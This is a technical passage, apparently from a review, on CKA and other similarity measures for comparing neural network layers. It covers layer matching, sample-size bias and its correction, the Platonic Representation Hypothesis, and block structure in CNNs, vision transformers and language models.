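| CCA, mean squared correlation | 87.8% | 87.8% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| PWCCA | 88.5% | 88.9% | 96.1% | 87.0% |
| Linear regression | 78.1% | 83.7% | 76.0% | 36.9% |

Every score did much better than guessing, and CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. The huge gap in the first experiment was therefore specific to that setting. Much of the change is probably because the transformer's layers all have the same width and there were many more examples per neuron. CKA has its clearest advantage when layers vary in width and the widest have many neurons relative to the number of examples.

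The rescaling step also tests whether the size of each direction carries information. CCA ignores rescaling, so its accuracy stays at 87.8%, while linear CKA's rises from 78.6% to 95.6%. The learned scaling factors must therefore be similar enough across separately trained networks to help identify the layer. After rescaling, CKA also shows a checkerboard pattern, which CCA cannot detect, in which attention and feed-forward sublayers each resemble others of the same type.

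The bandwidth σ mattered more here than in the image networks, where 0.4 and 0.8 times the median distance gave similar results. After the attention or feed-forward step, RBF CKA found 70.5% of the matches with σ at 0.2 times the median distance and 93.6% at 0.8 times.

### Later repetitions of the test

The result on convolutional networks has held up well. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and compared eight layers using 1,024 images. Linear CKA found 94.4% of the matches and RBF CKA 94.0%. The orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch, found 66.0%. CCA found exactly 12.5%, the rate for guessing among eight layers. This would be expected if every layer had more neurons than images, since CCA then gives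 every pair a perfect score.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, trained ten copies each of two larger image networks on CIFAR-10. The first, ResNet-18, is a convolutional network with shortcuts that add the input of each block of layers to its output. The second is a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens. Linear CKA found 96.1% of the matching blocks in ResNet-18 but only 34.8% in the vision transformer, where guessing would find 8.3%. PWCCA scored exactly at the guessing rate on both, as would a measure that always picked the same block.

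CKA's low figure on the vision transformer is hard to interpret because no other measure that Balogh and Jelasity tested did better. CKA may have missed real differences between blocks, or neighboring blocks may be so alike that the exact match hardly matters. Either way, the 2019 success does not extend to every transformer, even though the translation models gave good results.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, compared pairs of transformer language models (BERT) trained from different starting weights. Measured with PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer in its own model. With CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than either was to layers 4 or 10 of its own model. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that,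 averaged over five models, the most similar layer in another model was always the corresponding one, both for ordinary CKA and for a corrected version of it.

### Deeper networks

After showing that CKA could match layers, Kornblith and colleagues used it to study how depth affects a network. They took a ten-layer convolutional network and repeated its layers two, four or eight times. Accuracy rose from 94.1% in the original network to 95.0% at double the depth, then fell to 93.2% at four times the depth and 91.9% at eight times.

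The researchers then drew a layer map for each network, a grid of CKA scores between every pair of its layers. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last. To understand why, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's outputs to predict the image's class. Accuracy kept rising with depth in the shallower networks, but it stopped rising less than halfway through the deepest one.

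This result is the paper's best evidence that a high CKA score can indicate something about function, because the classifier uses the class labels and CKA does not. It shows that the later layers did not make the classes easier to separate linearly, though they could still have changed the representation in ways a linear classifier would not detect.

A 62-layer network with shortcuts showed no such run of redundant layers. Its map had a fine grid pattern, because activations taken just after a shortcut resembled one another, while activations inside the blocks did not. This follows from the design, since a shortcut carries the earlier representation forward and the layers inside a block have no direct copy of it.

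Comparisons between networks of different designs also produced orderly maps. The extra layers of a deeper network fell between the layers of a shallower one. CKA was the only measure that showed a meaningful correspondence between a ten-layer network without shortcuts and a 14-layer network with them. These maps are plausible, but they are weaker evidence than the matching test because nobody knows in advance which layer of one design should match which layer of another.

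### Wider networks and different training data

Kornblith and colleagues trained networks with between 4 and 4,096 channels per layer, ten at each width. As the networks got wider, the CKA between corresponding layers of separately trained copies approached 1. Early layers did so at smaller widths than later ones. Networks also tended to be more similar to others of the same width than to the widest ones.

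Wider networks may well learn more similar representations, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The scores came from the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set, while the first layer of the widest network outputs about four million numbers per image. The usual estimate of HSIC is too high when there are few examples relative to the number of outputs, so this bias could explain some of the rise towards 1.

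To compare networks across data sets, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and ten of the same size on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes. They compared the networks' layers on the test images from both. Networks trained on different collections had similar early layers but less similar later ones. This fits the common view that early layers detect general features, such as edges, while later ones specialize in the task.

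Training accounts for a large part of the similarity, since trained networks were much more similar to one another than to untrained ones. The researchers included untrained networks because the design of the network or the images themselves could also produce similarity, since even random filters preserve some of the structure of a photograph.

Another experiment compared networks trained with and without batch normalization, a step that standardizes activations during training. Accuracy was 93.9% with batch normalization and 91.5% without it, but the networks' representations were similar, differing most in the last convolutional layer.

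### Which directions two networks share

A high CKA score does not show how many directions two layers share. To examine this, Kornblith and colleagues multiplied each eigenvector uᵢ of one network's Gram matrix, XXᵀ, by the other network's Gram matrix, YYᵀ. XXᵀ stretches uᵢ by its eigenvalue λᵢ and leaves its direction unchanged. If YYᵀ does nearly the same, the two networks share that direction. The comparison uses the length of the resulting vector, ‖YYᵀuᵢ‖, and the cosine of the angle between it and uᵢ.

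These numbers are the ingredients of CKA. The numerator of linear CKA can be written as

tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = Σᵢ λᵢ uᵢᵀYYᵀuᵢ,

and because uᵢ has length 1, uᵢᵀYYᵀuᵢ is the new length times the cosine. A direction therefore adds a lot to the score if it has a large eigenvalue in X and YYᵀ also stretches it a lot without turning it much.

The four-input layers [2a, b] and [2a, c] from the previous section have a CKA of 0.94. Both Gram matrices multiply pattern a by 16, but the second maps pattern b to zero, so the layers share one of their two directions.

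Similarly, in the trained networks, the two Gram matrices acted alike on the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which spanned far fewer dimensions than the layers had neurons. In the 64-neuron averaging layer, the networks shared about ten dimensions. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the agreement in that layer may consist largely of a common way of separating them. The other fifty or so dimensions have little influence on the score, even if they differ considerably between the two networks.

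Kornblith and colleagues also calculated CKA separately for the images of each class and averaged the results. The scores were similar to those for all images together, so class separation does not fully explain the similarity between networks. The networks also arranged images within a class, such as different pictures of dogs, in similar ways.

### What a correct match establishes

The layer-matching test is useful because its correct answer does not depend on any similarity score. In *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) call this approach "grounding by design" and point out that it is only as good as the assumption behind it. Here the assumption is that layers at the same depth are more alike than layers at different depths, which is reasonable for a ten-layer convolutional network but less so for a very deep network in which dozens of layers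 do almost the same thing.

Starting weights can also affect what a network learns. Ding and colleagues found that BERT models with different starting weights varied somewhat in how well a classifier could use their representations. A score that correctly detected this variation could do worse on the matching test as a result.

The test also depends only on the order of the scores. If the correct layer scores 0.90, the match is correct whether the runner-up scores 0.40 or 0.89, and squaring every CKA score would leave the accuracy at 99.3%. The test therefore doesn't show whether a score of 0.8 is high. The margins can be small in practice. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) used CKA to identify the design of an unknown network from a list of candidates. The correct design scored highest for every network they tested, but some of the wrong designs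 scored nearly as high. This happened even when the correct candidate was an exact copy of the unknown network, although they sampled only 3,000 neurons from each of the unknown network's layers.

Most importantly, the test does not check whether a score responds to changes in what a representation can be used for. Ding and colleagues tested this by deleting principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with those with the least variance. They counted a change as detectable once it affected the score more than a different set of starting weights did. With CKA, the change became detectable after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, a classifier that used the layer to judge whether movie reviews were positive had fallen from 80% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. With PWCCA, the change became detectable after they had deleted 55% of the components and accuracy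 had fallen to 75%.

CKA's success at matching layers and its failure here plausibly both come from giving most of the weight to the directions of greatest variance. Separately trained networks have mainly these directions in common, so CKA finds the corresponding layer. But the score changes little when low-variance directions are lost, even if a classifier needs them.

A measure based on function can fail in the opposite way. Balogh and Jelasity tested model stitching, which connects the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small trained layer and measures how well the combination classifies images. Stitching identified only 35.3% of the matching blocks in ResNet-18. Even within a single network, it often rated a block as more similar to some other block than to itself. The trained layer could achieve high accuracy by feeding the second part activations unlike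 any it normally receives, so good performance did not require similar representations.

Balogh and Jelasity also measured how closely differences in CKA followed differences in the accuracy of a classifier trained on each representation. Among ResNet-18 blocks at different depths and from different starting weights, the rank correlation was 0.97 for CKA and 0.90 for PWCCA. When they removed components from a block, it was 0.72 for CKA and 0.78 for PWCCA. Removing components in the vision transformer gave correlations of 0.63 for CKA and 0.95 for PWCCA. CKA thus tracked accuracy well when the differences came from depth, as they do in the matching test, and less well when they came from removing low-variance directions.

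## Too few examples: how CKA overstates similarity

The scores in the experiments so far are estimates from samples. A researcher might compare two layers on a thousand images to estimate how similar the layers would be over all images of that kind. When the layers have many neurons and the sample is small, the ordinary formula overestimates their similarity, and even two tables of random numbers can score close to 1.

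### The score of two random matrices

The bias comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of an example with itself, a sum of squares, which can't be negative. Every Gram matrix therefore has a large diagonal, and any two of them are similar there even if the layers are unrelated.

To see how much this matters, let X and Y be independent matrices of random numbers, each with n rows and p columns, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A diagonal entry of XXᵀ adds up p squares that average 1, so it is about p. An off-diagonal entry adds up p products that average 0. It is as likely to be negative as positive, and its square averages p. There are n diagonal entries and about n² others, so the squared entries of XXᵀ add up to about

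np² + n²p = np(n + p),

and those of YYᵀ do too. When we multiply matching entries of the two matrices, the diagonals contribute np² and the other products roughly cancel. The score is therefore

CKA ≈ np² / (np(n + p)) = p / (n + p).

| Examples, n | Neurons, p | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

For layers of different widths p₁ and p₂, the baseline is 1 / √((1 + n/p₁)(1 + n/p₂)), a formula that Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, discuss. (It also applies to the weight matrices of two attention heads, with the length of the residual stream in place of the number of examples.)

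Comparing neurons instead of examples gives the same result. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that for independent data of this kind, the squared covariances between the neurons of X and those of Y add up to p₁p₂/(n − 1) on average. With 101 examples, each squared covariance averages only 0.01, but two layers of 1,000 neurons have a million pairs, so the total averages 10,000.

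The neurons of real layers are correlated, which lowers the baseline. The derivation still works if we replace p by the participation ratio, γ = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the layer's principal components. This ratio measures roughly how many directions the layer uses. If 1,000 neurons have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along each of the others, γ is about 110, and the baseline with 100 examples falls from 0.91 to 0.52. Correlations therefore make it hard to judge how much the bias affected the widest network of Kornblith and colleagues. If the four million or so outputs of its first layer were independent, the baseline on the 10,000 test images would be 0.998. Neighboring outputs of a convolutional layer are strongly correlated, so the real baseline is lower, but we can't calculate it from the width alone.

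The bias also affects layers that do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues consider two layers that each mix a shared random signal with noise of their own. Suppose the signal supplies half the variance of every neuron, which gives a true CKA of 0.25. Repeating the calculation above, the ordinary score comes out at about

(p × 1 + n × 0.25) / (p + n),

a weighted average of 1 and the true score. With 100 examples and 1,000 neurons that is 0.93, compared with 0.91 for layers that share nothing. The bias therefore squeezes the scale as well as raising it, so that a difference of 0.25 shrinks to about 0.02. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of examples, the score tends to 1 as the layers get wider, however weak the shared signal is.

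### Removing the diagonal

Song and colleagues published an unbiased estimator of HSIC, which deals with the problem at its source. Let K̃ and L̃ be the two Gram matrices with zeros on their diagonals, and 1 a column of n ones. Then

HSIC_u = [ tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3)).

The first term compares only the off-diagonal entries, so no example's similarity to itself enters the sum. The other two terms do the centering. Subtracting column means in the usual way would bring the problem back, because each mean includes the example it is subtracted from. Chun and colleagues show that the whole expression amounts to averaging over pairs, triples and quadruples of different examples.

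Debiased CKA uses this estimator for all three HSIC values in the CKA formula. It can be negative, and it needs at least four examples because the estimator divides by n − 3, but four are far too few in practice. In the earlier example with four inputs, ordinary CKA was 0.94 for the layers that shared their large direction and 0.06 for those that shared only their small direction. Debiased CKA gives 0.88 and −0.85. The second pair of layers does share a direction, so its score of −0.85 is mostly noise, which debiasing doesn't remove.

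Using an unbiased estimator of HSIC does not make CKA unbiased, because CKA divides one HSIC estimate by the square root of the product of two others. According to *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026), CKA has no unbiased estimator, but the remaining bias is usually small. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), debiased CKA was at most 0.0005 after shuffling 25,000 examples, for layers of 1,024 and 2,048 neurons.

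### Averaging over small batches

The unbiased estimator also makes CKA practical on large data sets. A Gram matrix for 50,000 images has 2.5 billion entries, and the formula with YᵀX helps only if the layers are narrow. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) splits the examples into small batches, calculates the three HSIC values for each batch, averages each value over all batches, and then calculates CKA from the averages. The result converges to the value for the entire data set, whatever the batch size.

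Averaging over batches works only with the unbiased estimator, because it reduces noise but not bias. For two unrelated layers with 1,000 independent neurons each, the ordinary formula would give a CKA of about 0.97 with batches of 32 examples, even after averaging over a million batches.

Small batches use fewer comparisons. Splitting 1,024 examples into 32 batches of 32 leaves about 3% of the pairs, because examples in different batches are never compared. Reshuffling the examples and going through them again adds new pairs, which is why *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) uses ten passes with batches of 256. The choice of batch size often makes little difference. *Objectives Matter* (2023) found no noticeable change in scores across batch sizes from 32 to 1,024 and samples from a thousand to a million examples.

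### Brain recordings with the images shuffled

The bias matters most in neuroscience, where brain scans yield many measurements per image but cover relatively few images. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, first compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. The ordinary score should climb from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range, according to the formula for unequal widths, and it did rise steeply. Debiased CKA stayed near zero throughout, as did a simpler correction that only subtracts the diagonals from the Gram matrices but is limited to linear CKA.

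They then compared two image networks, ResNet-18 and CORnet-S, with brain recordings of people looking at photographs. The fMRI recordings, which measure blood oxygen, came from three people who saw 720 kinds of object. The MEG recordings, which measure magnetic fields, came from 39 sensors at the back of the head in three other people, who saw 1,854 kinds of object. They made each comparison with the recordings in their true order, with the images shuffled, and with random numbers in place of the recordings.

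With ordinary CKA, both networks appeared to align well with the random numbers. The shuffled fMRI recordings scored only slightly below those in the right order, and shuffling made no difference to the MEG scores. Debiased CKA was zero for the random and shuffled data and small but positive for the fMRI recordings in the right order. It showed no alignment with the MEG recordings. Only the debiased scores showed the pattern known from earlier research, in which early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later ones.

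The ordinary score also distorts comparisons between brain areas. The primary visual cortex had 997 measurement points on average, and a face-selective area in the left hemisphere had 112. If the measurements from both areas were random numbers, the primary visual cortex would still score about twice as high against any given layer, because it has more measurement points.

Murphy and colleagues suggest that shuffling hardly changes the scores because ordinary CKA responds partly to what brain recordings look like in general. The participation ratio gives a simpler explanation. Shuffling the images preserves the correlations between measurement points, so γ and the baseline stay the same. This is consistent with another result from Murphy and colleagues. Matching the random numbers to each point's mean and spread didn't change the scores, and this matching doesn't create correlations between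 points.

### Too few neurons

Debiased CKA has the opposite problem when researchers can record only some of the neurons. Its denominator contains the HSIC of each layer with itself, which pairs every recorded neuron with itself as well as with the others. These self-pairings inflate the denominator just as the diagonal inflated the numerator. Chun and colleagues show that, if all neurons vary equally, debiased CKA comes out at roughly

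true CKA / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/q₂)),

where q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of recorded neurons. With 200 neurons from each of two populations that represent 300 equally important dimensions identically, the score would be 0.40 instead of 1.

Their own estimator also leaves out the self-pairings. They tested it on recordings from about a thousand electrodes in each of two monkeys. They first compared separate sets of electrodes within one brain area, where the similarity should be 1. Ordinary and debiased CKA gave values well below 1 that depended on the number of electrodes, while the new estimator came close to 1 even with few electrodes. Between the two monkeys, the new estimator gave a similarity of about 0.6 for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, 0.45 for V4, and 0.3 for the inferior temporal cortex, where object recognition takes place.

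Chun and colleagues dispute Murphy and colleagues' conclusion that debiasing makes CKA insensitive to the number of neurons. That conclusion holds for random matrices only because their true score is zero, and shrinking zero has no effect. The objection matters less for artificial networks, because researchers can usually record every neuron.

### Calibrating scores against shuffled data

Murphy and colleagues used shuffling as a check. Gröger and colleagues turn it into a correction that works for any similarity score. They shuffle the rows of Y, so that each example in one network faces an arbitrary example in the other, and recalculate the score. After 200 shuffles they take a threshold τ that about 5% of the scores exceed, and rescale the original score s:

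calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0).

In the example of the half-shared signal, s was 0.932 and the baseline was 0.909, which gives (0.932 − 0.909) / (1 − 0.909) = 0.25, the true CKA. In practice the result is slightly lower, because τ lies a little above the average shuffled score. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated and debiased CKA agreed closely in simulations. Shuffling takes little compute, because it only reorders the rows and columns of a Gram matrix. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an older graphics card.

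The method also corrects an error that debiasing can't. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 30-layer models have 900 pairs of layers that could score high by chance, and two 60-layer models have 3,600, so deeper models look more alike. The method applies the same shuffle to all layers, takes the highest score again, and calibrates the reported score against the maxima from repeated shuffles. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum doesn't work, as the simulations confirmed.

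### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These corrections have changed the debate over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a single model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. Their evidence was that better language models resembled vision models more closely when compared on 1,024 images and their captions from Wikipedia. They measured similarity mainly with mutual nearest neighbors, which finds each example's ten nearest neighbors in each representation and averages the overlap between the two sets.

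Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, which is exactly what inflates CKA. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models. Some had eight times as many neurons per layer as there were examples. They correlated each measure with the language models' ranking by performance:

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
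| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Most of the trend in CKA was therefore an artifact. How much remains is less clear, since the correlation is still 0.45 for calibrated linear CKA but absent for calibrated debiased CKA. All 204 pairs scored significantly above their shuffled baselines, so the similarity itself is real, but the CKA scores don't support the claim that it grows as models improve. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which examples are neighbors but not on the distances between them, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

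Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt even that. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 are about 1% of the data, so an overlap may only mean that both models group animals with animals. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million images and captions, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of this fall to scale, because ten neighbors cover a much smaller region in a larger collection. Scale can't be the full explanation, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the enlarged collections.

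Koepke and colleagues also used CKA to compare models on photographs with long captions. Pairs of one vision model and one language model scored 83–92% as high as pairs of vision models. With RSA, which ranked all the distances between examples, the figure was only 51–58%. Three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA, so a high CKA score on this data mostly reflects agreement about broad categories.

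In the latest reply, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the convergence isn't only local. They connect all examples in a representation by the shortest possible network of links and count the links that two models share. After calibration, this measure also rises with model size, and across the 204 pairs it has a rank correlation of 0.968 with mutual nearest neighbors. But such a network always links each example to its nearest neighbor, so at least half of the links are local and the close correlation is not very surprising. When they also required the distances to match, the agreement fell to 35–39% of its original level under a moderate requirement and to about 6% under a strict one, and the trend with model size flattened. CKA compares the sizes of similarities and not just their order, so it should show less convergence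 than a count of shared neighbors.

### Earlier results after correction

The layer-matching results of 2019 don't depend on the bias. For a given layer, the bias favors whichever candidate uses the most directions, whether or not it is the right match, so it could have caused mistakes but not so many correct matches. The finding that wider networks learn more similar representations is less secure.

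No correction for chance can separate the similarity two networks have learned from the similarity caused by their shared inputs. Chun and colleagues give the example of two layers with random weights that receive the same inputs. With enough neurons, both layers preserve the distances between the inputs, so their true CKA is 1 even though neither has learned anything. Gröger and colleagues report that calibrated CKA stayed at zero for unrelated random networks with shared inputs, but linear layers of this kind can produce that result only if the inputs have many more dimensions than the layers have neurons. Comparisons with untrained networks, like those of Kornblith and colleagues, are therefore still necessary. Correction also doesn't change how CKA weights directions or how much a few extreme examples influence it.

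Shuffling requires the examples to be interchangeable. Tokens from the same sentence, like those in the translation experiment, are not interchangeable, and neither are frames from the same video. Shuffling them individually makes the baseline too low, because the data contain fewer independent examples than rows. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that keep such groups intact.

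## Layer comparisons in wide, deep and transformer networks

In a layer map colored by score, a bright square on the diagonal marks a run of layers that all resemble one another. Kornblith and colleagues found such a run in a convolutional network that was too deep for its task, where the later layers did little to separate the classes. Researchers have since found bright squares in much larger networks, including language models, and some use the squares to choose which layers to delete. Whether this is justified depends on why the scores are high, and there are several possible reasons.

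### Blocks in wide and deep networks

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith named these squares "block structure" in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*. They trained two series of ResNets, whose layers form small units with a shortcut around each. One series had the standard width and 32 to 164 layers. The other had 14 to 38 layers and up to ten times the standard number of channels. The researchers trained ten copies of each network and used the small-batch estimator to compare every pair of layers on the test images.

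The smaller networks showed the same fine grid that shortcuts had produced in 2019. In the widest and deepest networks, a large block of layers, mostly in the last two of three stages, had nearly identical representations. Every copy had such a block, though its size and position varied. It also appeared in networks without shortcuts.

To test whether network size alone caused the block, Nguyen and colleagues kept the design fixed and reduced the number of training images. Narrow networks that had no block after training on all of CIFAR-10 developed one when trained on less data. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, only deeper networks developed a block. The block therefore depends on a network's capacity relative to its task and data.

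The immediate cause is a single dominant principal component. Sharing one is enough to give two layers a high score. Suppose the largest component holds a share f of the variance in each of two layers and places the examples identically in both. CKA is then at least

f² / (f² + (1 − f)²),

however much the layers differ otherwise. This minimum is 0.94 when f is 0.8 and 0.99 when f is 0.9. The score is usually higher still, because the remaining variance is rarely all in one direction. With f at only 0.5 and the rest spread evenly over 50 directions, CKA is already 0.98.

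Nguyen and colleagues found that the layers inside a block shared a single dominant component. Removing this component from the activations before calculating CKA made the block almost disappear. In networks without a block, the largest component accounted for only a small share of the variance.

The layers inside the block still changed their input. Each ResNet layer applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and it had a similar effect inside and outside the block. But these changes helped little with the task. The accuracy of linear classifiers trained on each layer rose steadily with depth in networks without a block and barely improved inside a block.

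They then deleted units one by one from the end of each stage, leaving the shortcuts in place so that activations could still pass through. Deleting units from the middle stage hardly affected accuracy in networks with a block, but such deletions hurt accuracy in networks without one. They suggested that a block could indicate redundant parts of a network and help to compress it.

A less expected result was that representations inside the block differed greatly between separately trained copies of a network, while layers outside it had counterparts in other copies, as in the 2019 matching test. This fits poorly with the earlier finding that wider networks learn more similar representations, which came from the ordinary formula rather than the unbiased estimator. More capacity can make separately trained copies less alike, at least when the networks are very large relative to their data.

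### The images behind the block

The block appeared in every copy, but its content differed between copies. The same three researchers explained this in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* by measuring each test image's value along the dominant component. Most values were small, but a few were orders of magnitude larger than the median. The images with these large values all had blue backgrounds in one copy of the 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another. The layers in a block shared a component because the same images dominated throughout the block.

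A small fraction of the images can dominate the CKA between two layers. Suppose 1% of the images produce an activation of 30 along one direction, the other images produce 0 there, and all other directions together have a variance of 1. The variance along the first direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 30² = 8.9, or 90% of the total. If two layers both have this pattern for the same 1% of images, their CKA is at least 0.98, even if their representations of the other 99% are completely different.

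Leaving out the 10% of test images with the largest values eliminated the block in all three copies that the researchers examined, and in one copy leaving out 1% was enough. They also made solid-color images using the color of an image's top-left pixel. The copy that responded to blue backgrounds reacted more strongly to solid blue than to the original photographs, but not to solid white, and the copy that responded to white did the reverse. Networks trained on tissue scans also had dominant images, which in one case were scans with a clear pink background.

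In a 110-layer network, the block formed early and the map changed little after the first 20 of 300 epochs (passes through the training data), but the dominant images kept changing until much later. Two maps can therefore look the same even when they come from different representations.

Networks can also perform well without a block. The 2022 study added a penalty during training whenever a layer's largest component held more than 20% of the variance. This removed the block without reducing accuracy, and slightly improved accuracy on CIFAR-100 and with small training sets. Randomly altering the colors of training images also weakened the block, as expected if background color caused it. The researchers caution that such changes to training may affect accuracy for reasons unrelated to the block.

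The high scores in the block came from a minority of images that share a simple property, so they do not show that dozens of layers represent all images in nearly the same way, as the 2020 maps suggested. The deletion results remain valid because they measured accuracy directly, and they showed that the layers in the block contributed little in those networks. The scores alone could not have established this, since a few dominant images can hide large differences in how layers represent the others.

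### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

Shortcuts can also produce high scores, as they do in nearly all transformers. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared four vision transformers with two ResNets, most of them trained on a dataset of 300 million images. The ResNet maps fell into distinct stages, with low scores between early and late layers. The transformer maps were much more uniform, and even layers far apart had fairly similar representations.

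The researchers then compared the two kinds of network directly:

| ResNet layers | Most similar transformer layers |
|---|---|
| First half | About the first quarter |
| Second half | About the next third |
| None | The last third or so |

The last group of transformer layers probably has no counterpart in these ResNets because it mainly processes the class token, which the ResNets don't have. The class token is an extra token that the transformer uses to classify the image.

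Raghu and colleagues also tested a plausible explanation for why so many early ResNet layers correspond to so few transformer layers. A convolutional layer combines only neighboring parts of an image, so a ResNet needs many layers to bring distant parts together, whereas an attention head can draw on the whole image even in the first layer. They measured the average distance over which each head in the transformer's first layer attended, grouped the heads by this distance, and calculated CKA between each group's outputs and the early ResNet layers. Similarity fell steadily as the distance grew, so the heads that attended to nearby parts of the image had learned representations most like those of early convolutional layers.

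To explain the uniform maps, they compared the size of what each shortcut carries forward with the size of what the layer adds. The shortcut's share was much larger in transformers than in ResNets. The class token passed mostly through the shortcuts in the first half of the transformer, and the tokens for parts of the image did so in the second half.

The researchers then trained transformers without the shortcuts in one layer. The similarity map split in two at that layer, because the layers before it had little similarity to those after it. Accuracy fell by 4% when the layer was in the middle of the network. This is strong evidence that the shortcuts contribute to the similarity across layers, since removing them reduced it.

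A simple calculation shows why shortcuts raise scores so much. Suppose a layer adds an update to the residual stream that is uncorrelated with the stream, has its variance distributed over the same directions, and is ε times as large. The CKA between the stream before and after the update is then

1 / (1 + ε²),

which is 0.99 for an update one tenth the size of the stream. After 24 updates of that size, all uncorrelated with one another, the stream still has a CKA of 1 / (1 + 24 × 0.01) = 0.81 with its starting point. Yet the 24 layers may have computed 24 unrelated things. In a network with shortcuts, a high score between neighboring layers can simply mean that a layer's contribution is small compared with what earlier layers have accumulated. A small contribution can still be essential.

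The shortcuts also preserve information about location. Raghu and colleagues calculated CKA between single tokens in the last layer and patches of the input image. Tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patches, while the corresponding positions in a ResNet were similar to patches over a wide area. The difference shrank when they trained a transformer to classify images from the average of all tokens instead of the class token. How a network classifies images can therefore affect how its layers represent them, and the 2021 comparison was partly a comparison of these two classification methods.

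*Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that the layers of many vision transformers fall into a few consecutive groups with similar representations. To test whether each group repeats one computation, the study built a replacement for DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, using only two sets of layer weights, each applied repeatedly. A linear classifier on the replacement reached 96% of its accuracy on the original, and 98% when the replacement had three sets of weights. This is better evidence of repetition than high similarity between layers, although a replacement trained to imitate a network may compute similar outputs in a different way.

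### Blocks in language models

Maps of language models often have a bright region as well. *The Structural Scalpel* (2025) finds one in the deep layers of LLaMA2-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, and interprets it as redundant information. *CAST* (2025) divides transformers into phases of feature extraction, compression and specialization, and takes the boundaries in an RBF CKA map as confirmation that the phases perform different operations. Neither conclusion follows from a map alone, because dominant components and small updates can produce the same pattern.

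Dominant components are certainly present in some language models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the largest component in each layer of Pythia-160M, a small 12-layer model, using 65,705 activations from 88 articles:

| Where in the network | Share of variance in the largest component |
|---|---|
| Initial token codes | 5% |
| Layer 0 | 10% |
| Layer 1 | 21% |
| Layer 2 | 59% |
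| Layers 3 to 7 | 91–93% |
| Layer 8 | 87% |
| Layer 9 | 78% |
| Layer 10 | 45% |
| Layer 11 | 64% |
| After the final normalization | 6% |

In untrained copies of the model, the share was at most about 5% in every layer, so training creates the dominant component. If layers 3 to 7 have the same dominant component, which is likely given their shortcuts, then by the formula above the CKA between any two of them is at least 0.99. A map of this model would then have a bright square in the middle, however much those layers differed in the rest of their variance.

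In the last row of the table, normalization brings all tokens to a similar size, so a few tokens with huge activations no longer dominate, and the largest component's share drops from 64% to 6%. Layer maps can therefore depend heavily on where the researcher records the activations. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) records them at 11 points in each layer, including the normalized inputs and the outputs of the attention and feed-forward computations before they are added to the residual stream. A 32-layer model then has 352 points and about 62,000 pairs to compare. This map is harder to read, but it shows what each layer adds as well as what has accumulated.

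### Merging layers in language models

Layer maps can be used to find layers that a model can do without. Removing whole layers speeds up a language model more than thinning out every layer does. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs*, set out to reduce the number of layers by merging similar neighbors. They drew CKA maps of several LLaMA-family models and found bright patches among the intermediate layers, which they took as evidence of "high functional redundancy".

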